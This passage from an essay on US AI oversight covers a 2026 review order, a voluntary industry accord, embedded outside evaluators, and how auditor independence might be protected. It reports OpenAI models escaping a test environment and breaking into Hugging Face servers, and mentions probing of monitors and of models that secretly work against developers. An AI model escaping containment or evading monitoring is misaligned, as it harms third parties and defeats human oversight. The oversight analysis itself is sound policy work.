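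De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models in advance and keep some tests classified, but argues that they can still publish the threshold that triggers a review. US export rules did this for encryption for decades by stating the key length, in bits, at which controls applied. A company could work out its obligations while the government's methods stayed secret.

The comparison is helpful but inexact, because the length of a key is a fixed number that anyone can check, whereas a model's measured hacking ability depends on who tests it and how. A developer could also use an exact score to work out how far to weaken a model's performance in the test. De Mooy therefore suggests a public screen, based on computation or broad types of capability, alongside the secret benchmark. She also wants written reasons, a right of appeal and a fixed time limit, after which the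 developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific law. Publishing those procedures would not help a hacker. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction to Mitchell. He accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

The administration has defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing. Semafor's columnist argued that the science of AI safety was so immature that there was little to disclose yet, and that the review's real purpose was to give the government early notice of what was coming. The framework is seven pages long, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed method for judging safety, which fits his view. But officials had already decided which organisations could use which models, and they could explain those decisions whatever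 the state of the science.

Other writers defend the scheme's light requirements because a government with power over releases could abuse that power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that voluntary testing lets the government evaluate models without making their release depend on political demands. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the lack of a licensing requirement for a similar reason, but warned against using the order to punish companies. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that he would watch for pressure on companies to change their products to suit the president.

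The danger is real, but June's events suggest that a voluntary scheme does little to prevent it. Commerce officials took Anthropic's models off the market using a power unrelated to the review. A compulsory scheme with published grounds, deadlines and appeals might have restrained them more. The legal scholar Rozenshtein, writing in Lawfare, called the export letter "standardless". He noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

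The secrecy also weakens the protection that a voluntary process is supposed to give. The Center for American Progress points out that officials could approve one political party as a trusted partner before an election and reject the other without anybody knowing. It gives no evidence that this has happened. Warner has proposed a bill that would replace voluntary access with a compulsory NSA review, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would cover developers who decline to take part in the voluntary process, but unless Congress also required published rules and a right of appeal, it would give officials more power without making abuse easier to detect.

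### The September accord

In July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack, but evaluators also need to know whether it will do so unasked. In September, several large companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that partly addresses this need.

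Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for keeping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

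The accord covers a wider range of dangers than the June order and applies to companies throughout the year, not just before a release. But the companies will write the controls, hire the auditors and review their own compliance. The government gains no new access to models and no power to act if an auditor finds a problem. The first deadline was still weeks away at the time of the meeting, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

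### Weaker or stronger than before

Whether the order weakened oversight depends on what it is compared with. The table uses three baselines: Biden's order and the testing done under it in late 2024, the situation just before June 2026, and the draft that Trump declined to sign.

| | End of 2024 | Spring 2026 | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on developers | Report training plans, security and test results | None | None | None |
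| Government access before release | By agreement with two developers | By agreement with a few developers | Voluntary, up to 90 days before release to partners | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Dangers in view | Cyber, biological and others | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber | Cyber |
| Published test results | Some | Some | Not required | Not required |

The signed order is weaker than the May draft, almost entirely because it shortens the review from 90 days to 30. The loss looks larger when the order is compared with an earlier draft, which would reportedly have made the review compulsory. Drafts are poor baselines because the apparent loss depends on which one is chosen, officials may ask for more than they expect to get, and nobody ever had to meet a draft's standard. The shorter review is evidence about who influenced the order, but the public did not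 lose a protection it already had.

The order made the review of models stronger than it had been in the spring of 2026. It brought in the NSA's expertise, set a period for testing and gave the government a say in who gets a dangerous model first. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls it a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order, because a compulsory system would need a benchmark that measures dangerous capabilities. But the comparison with spring 2026 favors the administration, which had itself removed the earlier reporting duty. Warner complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

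A claim of erosion is best measured against the rules and practices at the end of 2024, because they were actually in force. Since then, developers are no longer legally required to tell the government about dangerous test results, the main review has narrowed to cyber capabilities, and CAISI has stopped publishing reports. The order caused only part of this. Trump had revoked the reporting requirement 16 months earlier, and officials halted CAISI's reports in a separate decision.

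Even on that comparison, the government's influence over releases has grown. The present administration has taken a leading American model off the market, which the Biden administration never did. Meanwhile, the rules governing that influence have become fewer and harder to see. "Erosion" describes the loss of duties and public information well, but not the change in the government's power over developers.

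The framework itself is the natural baseline for judging anything that happens after July 2026. If officials later raise the threshold, shorten the usual review to ten days or exempt another kind of model, someone would need the original seven pages to notice. The companies that took part have seen them, but they have little reason to complain about a rule that becomes easier to meet. Giving each dated version to the relevant congressional committees in confidence would let someone outside the administration and the industry compare them.

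## Who should choose and pay the evaluators

In late 2026, AI developers chose most of their third-party evaluators (private or nonprofit bodies outside both the developer and the government). Developers also decided how much these evaluators could see, and could usually end the work. Any of the companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw partway through and redact its own non-public information. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be tactful even if it never takes money from the company.

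### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), an embedded evaluator can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and speak directly to staff. This could reduce information capture, because the developer would no longer choose everything the evaluator sees.

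The nonprofit METR got the widest access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings but could require narrow redactions, which METR could question in public. This was an advance on METR's early work with developers, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described as informal pilots without formal commitments on access.

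Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, started in the lowest tier.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year, although the commitments may cover more than a year.

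Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is more commercial. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also listed independence as a requirement, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but the managers of the joint business may still want to keep Anthropic's goodwill.

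OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No veto over findings; narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | The company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
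| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; limits on using what staff tell them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; no published results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

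Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's conditions. OpenAI pays the computing costs but no fee, approves each team member, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

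Apollo Research may publish information from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement. This protection is useful because readers can at least see where the evidence is incomplete.

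Critics thought OpenAI had fallen short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Under Apollo's terms, assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work yet existed, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

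Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the terms did not meet the pledge, but welcomed the fact that OpenAI had accepted valuable work from credible partners without being forced to. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, so political pressure probably helped bring them about. Goodfire's role looks more like consulting than auditing, since its findings go mainly to the people whose work it examines.

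A company can have good reasons for limiting what evaluators see and publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them, which is normal practice for security flaws. Evaluators can also have security breaches. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

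But short visits can weaken an investigation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who studied the July attack on Hugging Face at first had only two days at OpenAI's offices, then got four more. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

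The terms also depend on bargaining. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. An evaluator with less money or a weaker reputation than METR might have had to accept the first offer.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on who should choose and pay an auditor took place in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory picked and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some factories, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

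The sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- Each plant received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians returned to a random selection of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
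- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that passed. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not.

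Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new one. We therefore cannot blame the old system's false reports on a few dishonest or incompetent people. For the same reason, it is risky to rely on evaluators' good reputations to protect AI testing.

At the end of the experiment, plants under the new system also emitted less pollution than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, that difference would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its severe penalties for extreme cases. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

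A simple calculation helps explain the result. Suppose an auditor cares only about money and would lose a client by reporting a violation. The auditor will report honestly if

p × L ≥ V

V is the future profit from keeping the client, p is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor would then lose. To use invented figures, if a developer is worth $2 million in future profit to an evaluator and the chance of exposure is 5%, the loss would have to be at least $40 million to deter a false report. Few small evaluators have that much to lose. If re-checks raise the chance of exposure to 25%, a loss of $8 million is enough. If somebody else assigns the work, so that an evaluator no longer loses a client by writing a harsh report, V falls to nearly zero and even a small penalty is enough.

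For a nonprofit such as METR, V is mostly access rather than profit. Even if METR refused every payment, it could not do its work if developers stopped giving it access. Ending payments by developers therefore solves only part of the problem.

A study of credit ratings is consistent with the Gujarat result. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) examined the period when the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds, a few years after its competitor Moody's had done the same. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Once issuers paid both agencies, the difference disappeared. This was not a randomised trial, but the comparison with Moody's makes it harder to attribute the change to better bonds.

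Neither study applies directly to AI. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the result with a legal limit, but evaluators have no agreed limit for a model's ability to help a hacker. Two honest teams can also get different scores by giving the model different tools. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be difficult without a trusted second measurement, and they might copy one another's methods to avoid disagreeing.

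Random assignment also works better in a large pool. With hundreds of plants and many auditors, it is hard for a plant to befriend its auditors. There are only a few leading AI developers, and only a few evaluators have the skills to test for any one danger. If evaluations were randomly assigned between two teams, each developer would soon know both.

Gujarat's regulator could also order a polluting plant to close, but American evaluators have no such authority behind them. Even with that authority, more checking does not always help much. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen Gujarati plants, and compliance rose only slightly. They thought the extra inspections were poorly targeted, because those inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones officials chose themselves. An AI scheme might therefore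 assign evaluators at random but let officials decide which models need the closest examination.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of their reform together. Random assignment alone might have achieved much less, particularly if nobody had repeated the measurements.

### A clearinghouse between developer and auditor

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The federation wants Congress to create a body that would accredit and oversee auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. This would stop developers from dropping auditors for being too strict, and auditors from winning work by promising to be lenient.

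Its memo overstates the problem by saying that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by firms they select. CAISI and UK AISI also test models. But developers mostly control access in those cases too, so the argument for a neutral intermediary still holds.

Industry funding need not compromise such a scheme, because a developer could pay the same amount whatever the auditor found, as with FDA user fees. But letting developers bargain over the clearinghouse's budget or deadlines could compromise it. The memo proposes making the fees voluntary, which would force the clearinghouse to keep its largest contributors happy. Compulsory fees would remove that pressure but would need more support in Congress.

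Congress has considered a similar system for credit rating agencies. After the agencies gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, the Senate voted in 2010 for a board to assign agencies to new securities of that kind. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never put it into practice. An AI clearinghouse would probably face opposition from both developers and established auditors, who would lose the freedom to choose whom they work with.

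The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a narrower plan for the US order on reviewing models, in which the Defense Department would designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres' contracts restrict work for other clients, so they would not depend on developers' money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, so using them would be quicker than founding a new body.

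This would protect well against commercial pressure but poorly against political control. The research centres depend on the Defense Department, which has blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. Even if one of these centres judged Anthropic fairly, the company would have reason to doubt the judgement.

### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that developers should still choose who regulates them, but only from private regulators licensed by the government. The government would set the results these regulators must achieve, such as a maximum level of some risk. Each developer would have to pay one of the regulators for its services and obey its rules. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw their licences.

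Private regulators would address the lack of capacity because they could pay technical staff more than CAISI can, and competition would reward those that found cheaper or better methods. They might also be less prone to information capture, since developers would find it harder to confuse well-paid staff.

One objection is that developers would shop for the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results and revoking the licences of regulators that fail. That could work for frequent harms, such as fraud carried out with a chatbot, but it is much less convincing for rare disasters. If the clients of a lenient regulator have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and those of a strict one have a 1% chance, both regulators will probably have no catastrophes on record after ten years (an 82% chance for the lenient one and 90% for the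 strict one).

The government could judge the regulators by their methods instead of their results, but then it would need much of the expertise it was trying to buy. The FAA had this problem when it supervised Boeing's in-house certifiers.

How the government pays private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled a market in which developers and regulators adapt to each other. They warn that if regulators are rewarded only for catching unsafe behaviour, developers will adjust to how closely regulators are looking, and regulators will have less reason to improve their methods. They recommend paying regulators regularly and stopping payments to any that miss something they should have found. This recommendation comes from a theoretical model, and nobody has tried it with AI companies.

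California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have applied a voluntary version of the idea. As first written, it would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. The protection was meant to attract developers who would otherwise not take part, but it would also have made an easy certificate more valuable, because a developer might have saved more in court from one lenient approval than it paid for certification.

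### Licensed auditors and compulsory audits

Other bills would leave private auditors in place and regulate them more closely. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, provides for licensed auditors. California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report auditors' misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, starting in 2028, of the developers it covers.

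Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors. It also raises L in the calculation above, because officials can revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. A register with a complaints system makes exposure more likely, which raises p. Neither changes V, the value of keeping the client. A compulsory annual audit prevents a developer from going without an auditor, but the developer can still replace a strict one unless the law forbids it.

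Some evidence suggests that supervising auditors helps even when clients still pay them. After the energy company Enron collapsed in a false-accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

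Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, so an inspector can tell whether one has cut corners. AI auditors do not have such standards yet. A licensing law passed too early could also make the methods of today's best-known evaluators mandatory and keep newcomers out. This would be entry-barrier capture by the auditors, and it would harm developers, among others.

Annual audits also work less well when models change every few months. An audit of a company's procedures could remain useful for a year, but a test of one model would soon be out of date. Embedded evaluators are better placed to notice changes between audits. A law could require both annual audits and embedded evaluators, and forbid the developer to choose the auditors or the evaluators.

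### Protecting the public evaluators

Governments will still need their own evaluators, at least to check the private ones and run classified tests. A law establishing CAISI could give it a fixed mission, a regular budget, a duty to publish and a director whom officials could not appoint and remove within four days. These provisions would make political control harder and more visible. With a larger budget, the centre would also depend less on what developers choose to tell it.

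A founding law would not guarantee independence. The FAA has one, yet its managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists. Congress can also underfund an agency it created. In its memo on the clearinghouse, the federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies in general less independent, which is one reason it wants some distance between auditors and the president. If the federation is right, the duty to publish may protect CAISI better than any rule about its director, because outsiders can see at once when an agency stops publishing.

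Cooling-off periods address the revolving door by barring officials from joining the industry for a time after they leave. Marc Law and Cheryl Long studied the effects of these laws on the commissioners who regulate American electricity and telephone companies in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (2011). In states with such laws, fewer commissioners went on to private-sector jobs, but commissioners also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may not have caused all of these differences, since the states that have them may differ from the others in other ways.

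The recruitment cost would probably be higher for AI testers. Suppose a tester earns $180,000 in government and could earn $600,000 at a developer. A one-year ban spent on a government salary would cost the tester $420,000 in lost pay, or $210,000 for each year of a two-year posting. Someone would also have to fund that salary during the ban. If CAISI paid ten leavers a year $180,000 each, it would spend $1.8 million, 18% of its present budget from Congress.

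A narrower rule would deter fewer applicants. It would bar testers only from joining a developer whose model they had recently tested, and would remove them from tests of any company they were discussing a job with. But patent examiners were also generous to firms that might have hired them and did not, so a rule that covers only job offers would miss some of this leniency.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different protection in *Tripartism* (1991). They wanted public-interest groups to have the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same right to take violators to court. A group would then be present when an official who had grown too close to a company negotiated with it. To keep the group itself from being captured, they suggested letting other groups compete for its place.

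Their argument for including public-interest groups is mainly theoretical. Experience with the FDA suggests that such groups have little influence if they join after the main terms are settled, since consumer groups saw the latest fee agreement only after officials and companies had drafted it. In AI testing, a public-interest representative could not easily see classified results, but could see how long each test lasted, what access the developer gave and any request to change either.

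Published thresholds, minimum test periods and a public explanation for any loosening would make gradual erosion easier to notice. A published threshold stops officials from quietly excluding a model, and a minimum period stops a developer from allowing only a week for testing. The drug-approval studies show that a fixed deadline can rush a decision, but there is no comparable evidence on what a minimum period would do for AI. It could encourage evaluators to fill the time with tests that reveal little. Letting them finish early if they published their reasons would avoid this.

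American courts already enforce something like a duty to explain. In 1981 the US road safety agency withdrew a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately justified the change. The Transportation Department issued a new requirement the next year. The case shows that such a duty can restore a protection, but it worked because there was a published rule, a party willing to sue and a court able to hear the case. Companies in a secret, voluntary framework are unlikely to sue when its requirements become easier to meet.

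A duty to explain may also make officials hesitate to adopt a strict rule as an experiment, because they would have to defend every later relaxation. Setting an expiry date for experimental rules in advance would help, since letting a rule lapse as planned would need less explanation than abandoning it under pressure.

### Signs an outsider could track

Four yearly measures would give outsiders some idea of whether evaluation was getting stronger. Outsiders would need to fix the definitions first, including which models count as new frontier models, to compare one year with the next.

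| Sign | What to count | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models tested | New frontier models that an outside body tested before release, divided by all new frontier models | METR listed two such tests in 2026 by early November |
| Days of access | Median business days with a version close to the released one | About a week for two Claude models in 2025 |
| Findings published | Reports that give the method, the limits on access and the results | CAISI published no assessments between early June and early November 2026 |
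| Releases changed | Models that a developer delayed, restricted or repaired because of an outside finding | No official count |

The first measure is the easiest to collect. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers which outside bodies had tested a particular model before its release. OpenAI named the British and American government institutes and three private groups for its o3 model. Developers' answers are fairly trustworthy because the evaluators they name could contradict them. METR's two tests covered one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they don't show how other developers behave.

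The share of new models that outside bodies test can rise while the quality of testing falls. Suppose they test 10 of 20 new models for 20 days each in one year, and 18 of 20 for five days each in the next. The share tested rises from 50% to 90%, but total testing time falls from 200 days to 90. Any count of testing days should also state how much access the evaluators had, because a month of asking a model questions may reveal less than a week with its safeguards removed.

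Counting published findings would show whether the public hears bad news as well as good. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Reports like that are a better sign than a long series of reassuring ones. The count should also record how long each report took to appear and whether the developer removed anything from it. If Transluce keeps its promise to list the requests that OpenAI refused, readers will be able to judge its report better than most.

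Releases changed in response to an evaluation are the hardest to count, because developers may fix a problem quietly or claim that they had already planned to. A year without changes could mean that the models were safe or that nobody acted on the findings, and the published reports can help readers tell which. If evaluators report a serious danger before release and the developer neither fixes it nor explains why not, the evaluation has failed to protect the public, even if it was independent, long and well paid.
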